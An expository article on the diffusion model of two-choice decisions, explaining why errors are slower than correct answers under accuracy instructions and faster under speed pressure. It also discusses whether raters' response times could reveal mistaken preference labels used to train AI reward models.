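# Fast errors, slow errors and the link between response time and confidence

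## Two-choice decisions and the diffusion model

A two-choice decision is a judgement between two options, such as whether a cloud of dots drifts left or right, whether a tone is high or low, or which of two paragraphs answers a question better. On each trial, psychologists record the answer and the response time, which runs from the appearance of the question to the answer. From many trials they calculate accuracy (the share of correct answers) and the average response times for correct answers and for wrong ones. The diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied to memory in 1978, is a widely used mathematical account of how these measures are related. It treats a decision as a process in which noisy evidence builds up until there is enough to answer.

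AI developers also use such judgements, paying people to choose between two AI responses and training models on the choices, some of which are mistakes. Response times are easy to log and might help find the mistakes, which could be the answers people rushed or the ones they struggled over.

Experiments support both guesses, sometimes in the same person. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, had three students judge the brightness of thousands of pixel patterns. On the easiest patterns, one student, K.R., took about 450 milliseconds for correct answers and 350 to 400 for errors. On harder patterns, K.R.'s errors were slower, at 900 to 1,000 milliseconds compared with 750 to 850 for correct answers. Singmann, in *Reanalysis of Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) with Diffusion Model and LBA*, found fast errors mostly when the students were hurrying, and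 slow errors at medium difficulty when they were taking care. The students made almost no errors on the easiest patterns when taking care, so K.R.'s fast errors there come from few trials. Still, flagging K.R.'s slowest answers as suspect would have caught mistakes on the hard patterns and missed those on the easy ones.

### The experiment

Each trial of the brightness experiment showed a square of gray, black and white pixels, and the student pressed one of two keys to say whether it came from a generally bright or a generally dark set. The share of white pixels took 33 levels, so some squares were obvious and judging others was little better than guesswork. The instructions changed every 204 trials. In speed blocks, students saw the message "too slow" after any answer that took longer than 550 milliseconds. In accuracy blocks, they saw "bad error" after a mistake on an obvious square. Response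 times stayed near 400 milliseconds in the speed blocks whatever the difficulty, but ranged from about 500 to 900 milliseconds in the accuracy blocks.

Many other experiments use moving dots. Some of the dots move together to the left or right while the rest jump about at random, and the experimenter makes the task harder by reducing the fraction that moves together.

### From evidence to an answer

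In the diffusion model, a running total of evidence starts at 0 when the question appears. It moves up with evidence for the correct option and down with evidence for the wrong one. The evidence added at each moment varies randomly around a constant average. The average rate of change is the drift rate, v, and the random variation is the noise. Obvious displays have a high v, and a display with no information has a v of zero. With unit noise, and as long as nothing stops the process, the total after t seconds has an average of vt and a variance of t. The average therefore grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, so when v is above zero, waiting longer makes the total more likely to favour the correct option.

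The process stops when the total reaches either +a, which gives a correct answer, or −a, which gives an error. A more cautious person has a higher a. Because of the noise, two trials with the same v can end at quite different times, and the total can reach −a even when v is positive.

The starting point need not be 0. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, told students in a moving-dots task that the dots would move in one direction in three quarters of the displays in a block. In the fitted model, the starting point shifted to about twice as far from the unlikely answer's boundary as from the likely one's. Response time also includes time spent on things other than weighing evidence, such as taking in the display and moving a hand or an eye. The model adds this non-decision time to the decision time. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength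 on the speed and accuracy*, estimated it at 347 milliseconds on average for six people who answered by shifting their gaze.

### Two formulas

When the evidence starts at 0, two short formulas follow, and Palmer and colleagues state both:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that nearly equals its argument for small arguments and levels off at 1 for large ones. At v = 0 the mean decision time is a². Times are in seconds if the noise variance is one unit per second.

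Each path that ends at +a has a mirror image that ends at −a, and the original is exp(2av) times as probable as its mirror image, however long it lasts. The odds of a correct answer are therefore exp(2av) to 1, which is the accuracy formula above in another form. The total at the moment of answering is +a with probability P and −a otherwise, so its average is a(2P − 1). Evidence accumulates at v per second on average, so this average must also equal v times the mean decision time. The mean decision time is therefore (a/v)(2P − 1), where 2P − 1 is tanh(av).

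With a = 1, an easy question with v = 1 gives 88% correct answers and a mean decision time of 0.76. A harder question with v = 0.5 gives 73% correct answers and a mean time of 0.92. The table also includes a hastier person, a more cautious one, and a question with no evidence either way.

| Boundary | Easy (v = 1) | Harder (v = 0.5) | No evidence (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 73%, 0.23 s | 62%, 0.24 s | 50%, 0.25 s |
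| a = 1 | 88%, 0.76 s | 73%, 0.92 s | 50%, 1 s |
| a = 2 | 98%, 1.93 s | 88%, 3.05 s | 50%, 4 s |

Being more cautious slows decisions, especially on harder questions. Going from a = 1 to a = 2 on the harder question raises accuracy from 73% to 88% but more than triples the time. On a question with no evidence, the extra time doesn't improve accuracy. The top row also shows why response times were flat in the speed blocks of the brightness experiment. With a low boundary, the noise soon ends every decision, easy or hard, so difficulty hardly affects response time.

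These are averages, and single trials vary widely around them. In Ratcliff and McKoon's first dots experiment, with fifteen students, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% between the easiest and the hardest displays, and mean response time rose from about 550 to 660 milliseconds. The time that marks off the fastest tenth of answers moved by less than 40 milliseconds, while the slow end of the distribution stretched by as much as 300. So a quick answer may come from an easy question or from a lucky or unlucky run of evidence on a hard one.

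Palmer and colleagues tested the formulas together. Both depend on the product av, so accuracy and response time must change together as the dots become easier to read. The formulas predict that the dot strength at which response time is halfway between its slowest and fastest is about 3.5 times the strength at which accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect. The ratio for the six observers was 3.4. The fit used response times only for correct answers, so it did not show how long errors take.

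The basic diffusion model predicts the same distribution of response times for correct answers and errors, because every path to a correct answer has a mirror image that leads to an error and takes equally long. K.R.'s data plainly contradict this. Ratcliff and Rouder fixed the problem by letting the drift rate and the starting point vary from trial to trial. Variation in drift rate produces slow errors, and variation in starting point produces fast ones. Some fast errors may fall outside the model because they are fast guesses, made without weighing the evidence.

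### What the instructions change

If the boundary represents caution, an instruction to hurry should lower it. Palmer and colleagues asked two observers, both co-authors, to aim for mean response times of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest dots. The fitted boundary rose from about 0.5 under the fastest instruction to 1.3 under the slowest. Squaring the boundary gives the decision time for a display with no coherent motion, which rose sevenfold, from 0.25 to 1.7 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder used different units, with boundaries at 0 and a and noise of 0.1. After conversion to boundaries symmetric around 0 and noise of 1, their three students had boundary values of 0.37 to 0.40 in the speed blocks and 0.74 to 0.93 in the accuracy blocks.

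Taking more time can improve accuracy only slightly. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022) gave a larger sample of 32 people the same dots task under both instructions. People took 650 milliseconds and got 76.2% right when told to be fast, and took 832 milliseconds and got 78.8% right when told to be accurate. The fitted boundary was about a quarter higher in the accuracy blocks, and the drift rate did not differ reliably. Desender and colleagues also sorted each person's errors into quick, middling and slow thirds. Each person made about 30 of the quick errors in the speed blocks and about 14 in the accuracy blocks, but made more of the slow errors in the accuracy blocks. People answered faster overall in the speed blocks, however, so these counts alone are not evidence that errors there were faster than correct answers.

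Researchers disagree about whether speed and accuracy instructions change only the boundary. Ratcliff and McKoon could explain their speed and accuracy data by the boundary alone, since the fitted non-decision times differed by only 6 milliseconds. But Desender and colleagues found non-decision times of 306 milliseconds under speed and 349 under accuracy. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* reports a similar result for children, with a higher boundary and a longer non-decision time but no change in drift rate. Singmann fitted each instruction condition separately and also found somewhat more extreme drift rates under speed, and *"Reliable organisms from unreliable components" revisited* lists several other studies in which drift rates or their variability changed. The large effect is on the boundary in all the fits described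 here, but hurried people may differ from careful ones in more than caution, and careful people may answer slowly partly because they take longer to look at the stimulus.

### Race models

Race models give each option its own tally of evidence instead of keeping a single running total, and the first tally to reach its threshold determines the answer. In *Winner takes all!*, Heathcote and Matzke (2022) present the diffusion model as the special case in which one tally loses whatever the other gains. In both kinds of model, higher thresholds make answers slower and more accurate. Race models extend easily to three or more options, which the diffusion model cannot handle. They also provide a final tally for the losing option, which some theories use to derive confidence.

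### Preference labels and the Bradley–Terry formula

A preference label records which of two items a rater judged better. For chatbots, the items are usually two responses to one prompt. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raters often mark their answer on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and developers commonly keep only the winner for training. The winner may still be a poor response. AI models now produce some of these labels, though nobody outside the companies knows what share. Only the human labels come with a human response time.

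*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgements that people make under instructions and time pressure, and points out that two reasonable raters may disagree. The diffusion model distinguishes such disagreement from error. The sign of a rater's drift rate indicates which item that rater would favour without noise, and a label counts as an error when the evidence ends at the boundary for the other item. Two raters with drift rates of opposite sign can therefore give opposite labels and both be right about their own preferences.

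Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score, r. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula, which Lambert writes out for two items i and j:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by raising the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the model gave the recorded choice a lower probability. When the scores differ by 2, the formula gives the higher-scored response an 88% chance of winning, and a label favoring the lower-scored response pushes on the scores about seven times as hard as a label favoring the higher-scored one. A labeling mistake on a clear pair can therefore distort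 the scores considerably.

This is also the diffusion model's accuracy formula. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) sets the drift rate equal to the difference in reward between the two items, so the probability of choosing i is 1/(1 + exp(−2a(r_i − r_j))). When the boundary a is 0.5, the two formulas are identical, and any other boundary only rescales the scores. Standard reward modelling therefore already includes the diffusion model's account of choices but not its account of response times.

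Response times carry information that choice labels lack. In the table, a hasty rater with a strong preference (a = 0.5, v = 1) and a more careful rater with a weak one (a = 1, v = 0.5) both choose the better item 73% of the time, so no number of labels could distinguish them. Their mean decision times differ fourfold, at 0.23 and 0.92 seconds.

It is much less certain whether that carries over to people reading AI responses. Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to decisions made in a single stage, with mean response times below about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Ratcliff and Rouder suspect that much slower decisions involve several attempts, perhaps with different information each time. Comparing two long responses is very different from judging a display of dots in about a second. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that with language the non-decision time may depend on the text. A rater who spends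 two minutes on a pair, for example, may have spent nearly all of it reading. Sawarni and colleagues ran their own preference-learning task on images, and they assume that all raters share one reward function. The formulas match exactly, but that does not show that the model describes how people compare long responses.

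## Why errors are slower when accuracy is stressed

The basic diffusion model cannot produce slow errors like K.R.'s on the harder patterns, because it gives errors and correct answers the same distribution of response times. A model that drops any one of the proof's assumptions can make the times differ.

### Equal times in the basic model

The mirror-image argument is easiest to follow if the evidence arrives in separate steps. Suppose the total evidence moves up by one with probability 0.55 and down by one with probability 0.45, and the person answers when it reaches +10 or −10. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate the diffusion model with simulations of a similar walk.

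A path that ends at +10 has ten more upward steps than downward ones. Reversing every step gives a mirror image that lasts equally long and ends at −10. The ten surplus steps each have a probability of 0.55 in the original and 0.45 in the mirror image. The remaining steps are half up and half down, so reversing them doesn't change their combined probability. The original is therefore (0.55/0.45)^10, or about 7.4, times as probable as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for a path that climbs straight to +10 and one that wanders for 200 steps, because both have a surplus of ten.

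The ratio of correct answers to errors is then 7.4 to 1, both among answers that take 10 steps and among answers that take 200. Because this ratio is the same at every response time, correct answers and errors have the same distribution of response times.

The continuous version follows by shrinking the steps. If each step has size δ and goes up with probability (1 + vδ)/2, the boundary lies a/δ steps away and the factor is

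((1 + vδ)/(1 − vδ))^(a/δ),

which approaches exp(2av) as δ goes to zero. Time does not appear in it. Adding non-decision time leaves the result unchanged, provided that reading and responding take no longer before an error than before a correct answer.

Ratcliff and Rouder credit the result to Stone (1960), in *Models for choice-reaction time*, and to Laming's 1968 book *Information Theory of Choice Reaction Time*. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Sequential Decision-Making* (2015) proves a version for Wald's sequential test, in which an observer collects evidence until the odds for one of two hypotheses reach a set level. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the noise and thresholds are symmetric, then once the decision is known, the decision time adds no information about which hypothesis is true.

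If one rater could judge the same pair afresh 1,000 times, with a = 1 and v = 0.5, about 270 of the preference labels would be wrong. About 27 of the 100 fastest labels would be wrong, and so would about 27 of the 100 slowest. Flagging slow answers would therefore work no better than flagging answers at random. Response times would still depend on how strongly the rater preferred one item, but not on whether a particular label was wrong. In this model, response time can help to find errors only if something besides the noise differs between trials.

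### Payoffs that reverse the order

Errors seldom take the same time as correct answers, and early experimenters disagreed about which were slower. Swensson's *The elusive tradeoff* (1972) explained the disagreement with an experiment in which volunteers judged whether a rectangle was tilted 45 degrees to the left or right. The rectangle was so nearly square that they could hardly tell which way its long side ran; for one man, W.L., the sides were in the ratio 63 to 62. The volunteers answered by lifting a finger from a key. They earned points for each correct answer and paid for the time they took, at up to $1.38 a second. Swensson raised or lowered the reward between sessions of 350 trials, which pushed the same person towards accuracy or speed. He removed answers faster than 250 milliseconds, which he counted as fast guesses.

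In W.L.'s fastest sessions, with about 19% errors, his errors were 41 milliseconds faster than his correct answers. In his most accurate sessions, with about 3% errors, they were 167 milliseconds slower. Difficulty also mattered. Another man, E.K., made fast errors at every level of accuracy on a fairly easy rectangle. On a harder one, with sides in the ratio 85 to 84, the errors in his most accurate later sessions were 125 milliseconds slower than his correct answers.

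E.K.'s early sessions with the harder rectangle were more extreme. The reward was so high that an error was worse than waiting 5 to 20 seconds, and many answers took over two or three seconds. In the five slowest of these sessions, errors were 775 milliseconds slower than correct answers, though that figure comes from roughly fifty errors, so its exact size is unreliable. E.K. still got 3% wrong, and taking longer had stopped improving accuracy.

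Swensson could then explain why earlier studies conflicted. Those that reported fast errors had mostly used easy displays and strong time pressure, while those that reported slow errors had used hard displays and stressed accuracy. A 1911 experiment by Henmon had found both. Ten people judged which of two lines was longer, one 20.3 millimetres and the other 20.0, and errors were more common among their fastest and slowest answers than among those in between. Swensson pointed out that the rectangle data would have looked much the same if pooled over all the payoffs.

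In 1986, Duncan Luce's review of the field, *Response Times*, still found few systematic studies of error response times and no theory that covered them. Ratcliff and Rouder draw the same rule from Luce and from Swensson: errors are faster than correct responses mainly when the task is easy and speed is stressed, and slower mainly when the task is hard and accuracy is stressed.

E.K.'s 3% error rate is a second problem for the basic model, because under the accuracy formula a person can make errors as rare as they like by raising the boundary. A single change to the model can account for both the slow errors and this limit on accuracy.

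### Drift variability

In the original 1978 work on memory, Ratcliff let the drift rate vary between trials, because a person may remember or attend to a studied word better on one trial than on another. Each trial's drift rate comes from a normal distribution with mean v and standard deviation η (the Greek letter eta). The experimenter knows only which condition the word or display belongs to, but some trials within that condition are easier than others.

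Ratcliff and Rouder explain the effect with two drift rates. On half the trials the drift rate is high, and people get 95% right in 400 milliseconds on average. On the other half it is lower, and they get 80% right in 600 milliseconds. Within each half, errors and correct answers take the same time, as the proof requires. In 200 trials, the 95 correct answers from the faster half and the 80 from the slower half average 491 milliseconds. The 25 errors average 560 milliseconds, because 20 of them come from the slower half.

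In the example, errors are slower on average than correct responses when hard and easy trials are pooled, because hard trials take longer and also produce most of the errors. If the experimenter could sort the trials by their true drift rate, the difference would disappear within each group.

The round figures exaggerate the gap between errors and correct answers, though. If both drift rates share one boundary, the formulas for accuracy and mean decision time imply that decisions with 95% accuracy take about 71% as long as those with 80% accuracy. A 200-millisecond difference would then require the harder decisions to take about 680 milliseconds, which is longer than the whole 600-millisecond response. With a non-decision time of 300 milliseconds, the same accuracies and a 600-millisecond mean for the harder trials, the gap would be about 30 milliseconds instead of 69.

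The gap depends heavily on the boundary. The table below gives mean decision times in seconds, calculated from the two formulas, for an equal mix of easy questions (v = 2) and hard ones (v = 0.5).

| Boundary | Easy question | Hard question | Share of errors that come from the hard question | Share of correct answers that come from the hard question | All correct answers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
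| a = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 76% | 41% | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| a = 1 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 94% | 43% | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| a = 2 | 1.00 | 3.05 | 99.7% | 47% | 1.96 | 3.04 |

The difference between the last two columns equals the extra time the hard question takes, multiplied by the difference between the two shares. Caution increases both the extra time and the difference between the shares. A higher boundary lengthens hard decisions much more than easy ones, because weak evidence takes longer to cover the extra distance. It also makes errors on the easy question extremely rare. At a = 0.5, the person gets the easy question wrong 12% of the time, and these quick mistakes make up a quarter of all errors. At a = 2, that happens about once in 3,000 trials, so practically every error comes from the hard question and takes as long as hard decisions do. The difference between the columns grows from 0.02 seconds to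 more than a second, although the drift rates stay the same.

When drift rates follow a normal distribution instead of taking just two values, the calculation is harder but the logic is the same. *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (Srivastava, Holmes and Simen, 2016) gives formulas for the mean, spread and skew of decision times, separately for correct answers and errors, and examines how variation between trials changes them.

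The normal distribution of drift rates also explains why E.K. could not get the error rate below 3%. On some trials the drift rate is negative, so the evidence points to the wrong answer, and waiting longer only makes an error more likely. As the boundary rises, accuracy approaches the share of trials on which the drift rate is positive. A ceiling of 97% corresponds to a mean drift rate of about 1.9 times η. Similarly, a rater who misreads one of two AI responses would not correct the label by weighing the misreading more carefully.

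### What the brightness experiment adds

Ratcliff and Rouder's brightness experiment tested whether drift variability could account for real response times. Each of the three students gave 8,160 answers over ten 35-minute sessions, with half the trials under each instruction. On average, 37.5% of the black and white pixels were white in the dark set of squares and 62.5% in the bright set, with a standard deviation of 18.75 percentage points in both. Because the sets overlapped a good deal, nobody could always be right. A half-white square, for example, was equally likely to come from either set. Ratcliff and Rouder therefore counted an answer as an error if it was less likely to be correct than the other answer for that level of brightness.

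Ratcliff and Rouder fitted each student's data with a single non-decision time and a single η for all 33 brightness levels and both instructions, and let only the boundary change with the instruction. The fits reproduced both the flat response times in the speed blocks and the crossover between slow and fast errors in the accuracy blocks. The drift rates were a linear function of the probability that a square came from the bright set, so two parameters determined them all. With the noise scaled to 1, the drift rates ran from −4.5 to +4.5, and η was 0.63, 0.93 and 0.82 for the three students. Variation of that size makes little difference when the drift rate is near 4.5, but when it is about 1, the variation makes some trials nearly guesswork and others fairly easy.

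A rough calculation with K.R.'s fitted values gives slow errors of about the right size. It uses a mean drift rate of 1 and replaces the normal distribution with two equally likely values, one standard deviation above the mean and one below. At K.R.'s boundary of 0.93 in the accuracy blocks, correct answers take about 850 milliseconds and errors about 1,060. Both figures are at or slightly above the top of the range that K.R. showed at medium difficulty. At K.R.'s boundary of 0.37 in the speed blocks, the gap between correct answers and errors shrinks from about 210 milliseconds to 5.

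That calculation also bears on whether drift variability (η) differs between the instructions. Singmann let it differ, and estimated it at or near zero in the speed blocks and between about 0.5 and 1 in the accuracy blocks. If drift variability comes from the squares and the students' memory or attention, an instruction to hurry should not eliminate it. But with a boundary as low as 0.37, response times would barely differ whether η was 0 or 0.8, so it cannot be estimated well from the speed blocks. Those blocks are therefore weak evidence either for or against a constant η.

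In two further experiments, three other students each gave 3,264 answers per experiment, with no change of instructions. In one, they judged whether a square was more red or more green. In the other, they judged whether two squares, one above the other, came from the same range of brightness or from different ones. The second task is a little closer to preference labelling, because neither square alone contains the answer. The response time gaps between errors and correct answers were generally similar to those in the brightness task, and the model fitted with η between about 0.7 and 1.4.

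Ratcliff and McKoon show by calculation that changing the boundary alone can determine whether errors are slower or faster than correct answers. They kept drift variability and starting-point variability, the usual source of fast errors, at about the sizes they had estimated from a dots experiment. Errors were slower than correct answers with a boundary of 0.8, in units where the noise is 1, and faster with a boundary of 0.4.

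### Whether drift rates really vary

A parameter that fits the data need not correspond to anything in the person. Tillman, Van Zandt and Logan (2020), in *Sequential sampling models without random between-trial variability*, review the independent evidence. Some of it comes from experiments in which researchers show the same display twice, far apart in a session, and count how often a person gives the same answer both times. If moment-to-moment noise caused all the errors, a person who was right 80% of the time would repeat an answer on 68% of pairs, being right twice on 64% and wrong twice on 4%. Ratcliff and colleagues found more agreement than noise alone would produce. Something in the particular display pushes the person toward the same answer both times, so a display that misleads someone once tends to mislead them again.

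Scalp recordings of electrical activity also support this explanation. When researchers sorted trials by the strength of a late signal related to the decision, trials with a more positive signal had higher fitted drift rates. Fitted drift rates did not differ when they sorted trials by an earlier signal related to seeing the display.

This evidence is good reason to believe that drift rates vary, but it doesn't establish that they vary at random. Tillman and colleagues suspect that much of the variation is systematic. They object that assuming a normal distribution only helps the model fit and doesn't help explain the decision. Jones and Dzhafarov argued in 2014 that, under some assumptions about how drift rates vary, such models could fit any data, though other researchers dispute this. Whether the variation is systematic matters for finding wrong labels. If it comes from something a company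 can measure, such as the length of a response or the rater's tiredness, that measurement might identify the hard trials more directly than response time does.

Estimating η for one person is also difficult. Van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2016) point out in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* that clear slow and fast errors usually come from experiments designed to produce them, with many thousands of trials. They simulated experiments with 50 to 200 trials per person, using a model in which the drift rate, starting point and non-decision time all varied, and tried to detect differences between groups of people. A simpler model without that variation detected differences in drift rate or boundary more often than the model that had generated the data. An earlier simulation that they cite could not recover individual differences in η. A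 rater with a few hundred labels would probably give too little data to estimate η, even if the model were right.

### Other causes of slow errors

Another possible explanation for slow errors is a boundary that falls over time. The odds of a correct answer at time t are then exp(2v·a(t)), where a(t) is the height of the boundary at that time, so later answers are less accurate. Swensson credits Pike with this result and adds that lowering the boundary is the best policy for someone who gains nothing more by looking longer.

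Errors may also be slow because people give up and guess. Heathcote and Matzke describe a model by Hawkins and Heathcote in which an internal timer races against the evidence, and the person chooses at random if the timer finishes first. This happens most often when the evidence is weak, so hard questions produce slow guesses, half of which are wrong. These differ from the fast guesses that Swensson removed.

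Race models can produce slow errors without any variation in drift rate. Tillman and colleagues simulated a race between two noisy tallies, one for the correct answer with an average rate of 4 and one for the wrong answer with an average rate of 0.5, running 10,000 trials at each threshold. At high thresholds errors were slower than correct answers, because the wrong tally usually finishes first only when the right one is unusually late. At low thresholds errors were faster, but by at most 10 milliseconds unless the starting points also varied. Fast errors in published data are usually at least 40 milliseconds faster than correct answers. The model still fitted several published data sets, including Ratcliff and Rouder's brightness experiment.

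The mirror-image proof fails for a race because the two tallies are separate. A single running total can also give unequal times for correct responses and errors if the noise has an unusual shape. Tillman and colleagues mention that Link and Heath showed this in 1975 for steps drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution.

These accounts lead to different advice about labels. If drift variability is the whole cause, a slow answer is more likely to be wrong only because it suggests that the trial was hard, so a company that already knew exactly how hard the trial was would learn nothing more from the response time. With a falling boundary, a timer or a race, a slow answer is more likely to be wrong even among repeated judgements of one pair by one rater with the same drift rate. The accounts are hard to tell apart using ordinary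 data, because they all predict slow errors when people are cautious.

### Decisions that take longer than a second

Ratcliff and Rouder built the model mainly for responses of under a second, and the longest times in the table are outside that range. They suspect that much slower decisions involve several attempts. If so, the first attempt may end without a decision, or with too little confidence to act on, and the person may apply a different standard to the next. E.K.'s 775-millisecond gap came from sessions with many answers of two seconds or more, so repeated attempts may have contributed to it, as well as a high boundary.

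Errors would probably still be slower than correct answers if people made several attempts, because hard questions would need more attempts and also produce more mistakes. But the formulas could no longer give the size of the gap. Reading time could also hide a gap of one second between wrong and right labels. If it varies by half a minute from pair to pair, the gap would be almost impossible to see without first accounting for the length of the text.

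## Why errors are faster when speed is stressed

Drift variability alone can make errors slower than correct answers but never faster, so it cannot explain the quick mistakes that W.L. made when Swensson's payoffs rewarded speed, or those that K.R. made on the easiest squares. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that the evidence does not always start at 0, so on some trials it starts closer to the wrong answer. The other is that people under pressure sometimes press a key without weighing the evidence at all. This difference matters for collecting preference labels, because a rater who starts closer to the wrong answer still chooses partly on the basis of the two responses, whereas a guess carries no information about them.

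### A head start for the wrong answer

People can move the starting point on purpose, as Ratcliff and McKoon's students did when they knew which way the dots were likely to move. It can also vary from trial to trial for reasons unrelated to the question. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* (Heathcote and Love, 2012) credits Laming with showing that this variability produces fast errors.

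Suppose a person with a boundary of 1 answers questions with a drift rate of 1. On half the trials the evidence starts at +0.5, halfway to the correct answer's boundary, and on the other half it starts at −0.5, halfway to the wrong one's. The two are equally common because the person leans one way before seeing the question, and the lean is as likely to be wrong as right. For a starting point x, Srivastava and colleagues give the mean decision time of correct answers, which in the notation used here is

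(2a/v) coth(2av) − ((a + x)/v) coth((a + x)v),

where coth is 1 divided by tanh. Changing the sign of x gives the time for errors.

| Starting point | Share correct | Mean decision time, correct answers | Mean decision time, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 97% | 0.417 s | 0.993 s |
| −0.5 | 64% | 0.993 s | 0.417 s |
| Both, equally often | 81% | 0.647 s | 0.465 s |

The evidence takes 0.417 seconds on average to reach the boundary nearer its starting point and 0.993 seconds to reach the farther one, whichever is correct. Errors are faster overall because 92% of them come from trials that started at −0.5, near the wrong boundary. Only 60% of correct answers come from trials that started near the correct boundary, and the other 40% took longer on average because they started near the wrong one. Van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues give the same reason in general terms, saying that a correct answer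 is fairly likely wherever the evidence starts, but most errors occur when it starts near the wrong boundary.

The head start matters less when the boundary is higher, because it saves the same half unit of distance while the total distance grows. In the example, errors are 0.18 seconds faster than correct answers at a boundary of 1, which is 28% of the time that correct answers take. At a boundary of 3, errors are 0.37 seconds faster, but correct answers take 2.98 seconds, so the difference is only 12% of their time. The difference levels off at about 0.38 seconds as the boundary rises further. Errors also become rare, falling from 19% of answers at a boundary of 1 to 0.4% at a boundary of 3.

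The effect of drift variability has no such ceiling over this range. In the earlier mix of easy and hard questions, it made errors 0.23 seconds slower than correct answers at a boundary of 1 and 1.08 seconds slower at a boundary of 2. The head start makes them 0.18 and 0.33 seconds faster at the same boundaries. If both kinds of variation affect one person, errors can be faster than correct answers when the boundary is low, but they become slower as the boundary rises. This is why raising only the boundary could turn fast errors into slow ones in Ratcliff and McKoon's calculation.

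Researchers agree less about why the starting point varies. According to Heathcote and Love, the most common explanation is carry-over from earlier decisions, since experiments usually ask for many answers in quick succession. For example, a rater who has just chosen the left-hand response several times might begin the next pair favoring the left. They also mention brain-scanning evidence that estimated changes in the amount of evidence a person requires correlate with changes in blood flow in areas linked to caution. *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* instead attributes the variation to changes in attention, arousal or fatigue.

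Some fast errors happen because part of the display misleads people early on. In the flanker task, people report the middle letter in a row and try to ignore its neighbours. When the neighbours match the other answer, quick answers are often wrong and slower ones are mostly right. Janczyk, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, review a model in which the neighbours push the evidence the wrong way for a short time and the push then fades. The model gives fast errors even if every trial starts at 0, but often too few, so Janczyk and colleagues recommend adding starting-point variability when quick answers are especially inaccurate. Unlike a random lean, the push comes from the item, so it would mislead many people in the same direction. The length or layout of an AI response might have a similar early effect on raters, though the reviewed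 experiments used simple letters, colours and positions.

### Answers without a decision

Ollman proposed in 1966 that people under time pressure mix real decisions with fast guesses. When they guess, they press a key as soon as something appears, or even earlier, and are right half the time. Fast guesses are easy to see in two experiments covered in Luce's 1986 review, Swensson's with rectangles and one by Blough in which pigeons distinguished wavelengths of light. Making the task harder did not change the distribution of response times below about 250 milliseconds, and only answers slower than about 300 milliseconds depended on what was on the display.

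Guesses make errors faster on average than correct answers because guesses are quick and account for a larger share of the errors. The table below assumes that a guess takes 250 milliseconds and that a real decision takes 400 milliseconds, whether it is right or wrong, and is correct 80% of the time.

| Share of trials with a guess | Overall accuracy | Share of errors that are guesses | Share of correct answers that are guesses | Errors faster by |
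|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 ms |
| 10% | 77% | 22% | 6% | 23 ms |
| 50% | 65% | 71% | 38% | 49 ms |
| 75% | 57.5% | 88% | 65% | 35 ms |
| 90% | 53% | 96% | 85% | 16 ms |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0 ms |

The difference in response time between errors and correct responses is largest when the person guesses on about half the trials. It shrinks with more guessing, because a person who always guesses gives only one kind of answer, which is right or wrong by chance. Extreme time pressure can therefore produce a smaller difference than strong time pressure.

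Some psychologists went further and explained the whole trade-off between speed and accuracy by guessing. On that account, someone who is always right when careful gets 75% correct by guessing on half the trials, without ever lowering a boundary. According to *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, such models usually explain the trade-off poorly. However, one by Dutilh and colleagues is better than diffusion-like models at accounting for response times with two separate peaks when error rates range widely. Most researchers now treat guesses as an addition to a diffusion or race model, and many discard very quick answers before fitting.

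### Five levels of time pressure

Most experiments compare one speed instruction with one accuracy instruction, so they don't test intermediate or extreme levels of time pressure. Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) used five levels in *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*. Twenty people each gave 5,000 answers over five sessions. On each trial they saw a small patch of stripes for 33 milliseconds and judged whether it tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. The stripes had one of five contrasts, and the scoring penalty for each second taken varied between blocks of trials. The settings ranged from "extremely fast", in which most people did little better than chance, to "extremely slow", in which there was no time pressure.

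Rafiei and Rahnev found that errors were 13 milliseconds faster than correct answers in the fastest setting and 38 milliseconds faster in the second fastest. Errors then became steadily slower relative to correct answers, and were 51 milliseconds slower in the slowest setting. In the fastest setting, the speed advantage of errors was largest for the most accurate people and almost absent for people near chance. These results leave out five people who could not answer quickly enough in the fastest setting, but the pattern was much the same with everyone included.

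They then fitted a diffusion model in which contrast could change only the drift rate and time pressure could change only the boundary. The model also included variability in drift and starting point, the usual ways of producing slow and fast errors. It still failed, and with the most popular fitting software, it predicted a difference of less than 10 milliseconds between the response times of errors and correct answers in almost every condition.

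Whether lowering the boundary can turn slow errors into fast ones depends partly on what happens to the range of starting points. If the range shrinks in proportion to the boundary, as the popular software assumes, then in Rafiei and Rahnev's simulations changing the boundary makes the difference between error and correct response times larger or smaller but never reverses it. If the range stays the same, errors can go from slow to fast, but at a very low boundary some trials would start beyond it, with the decision already made before the patch appears. When Rafiei and Rahnev allowed this, the fitted curve had roughly the right shape but still matched the data poorly.

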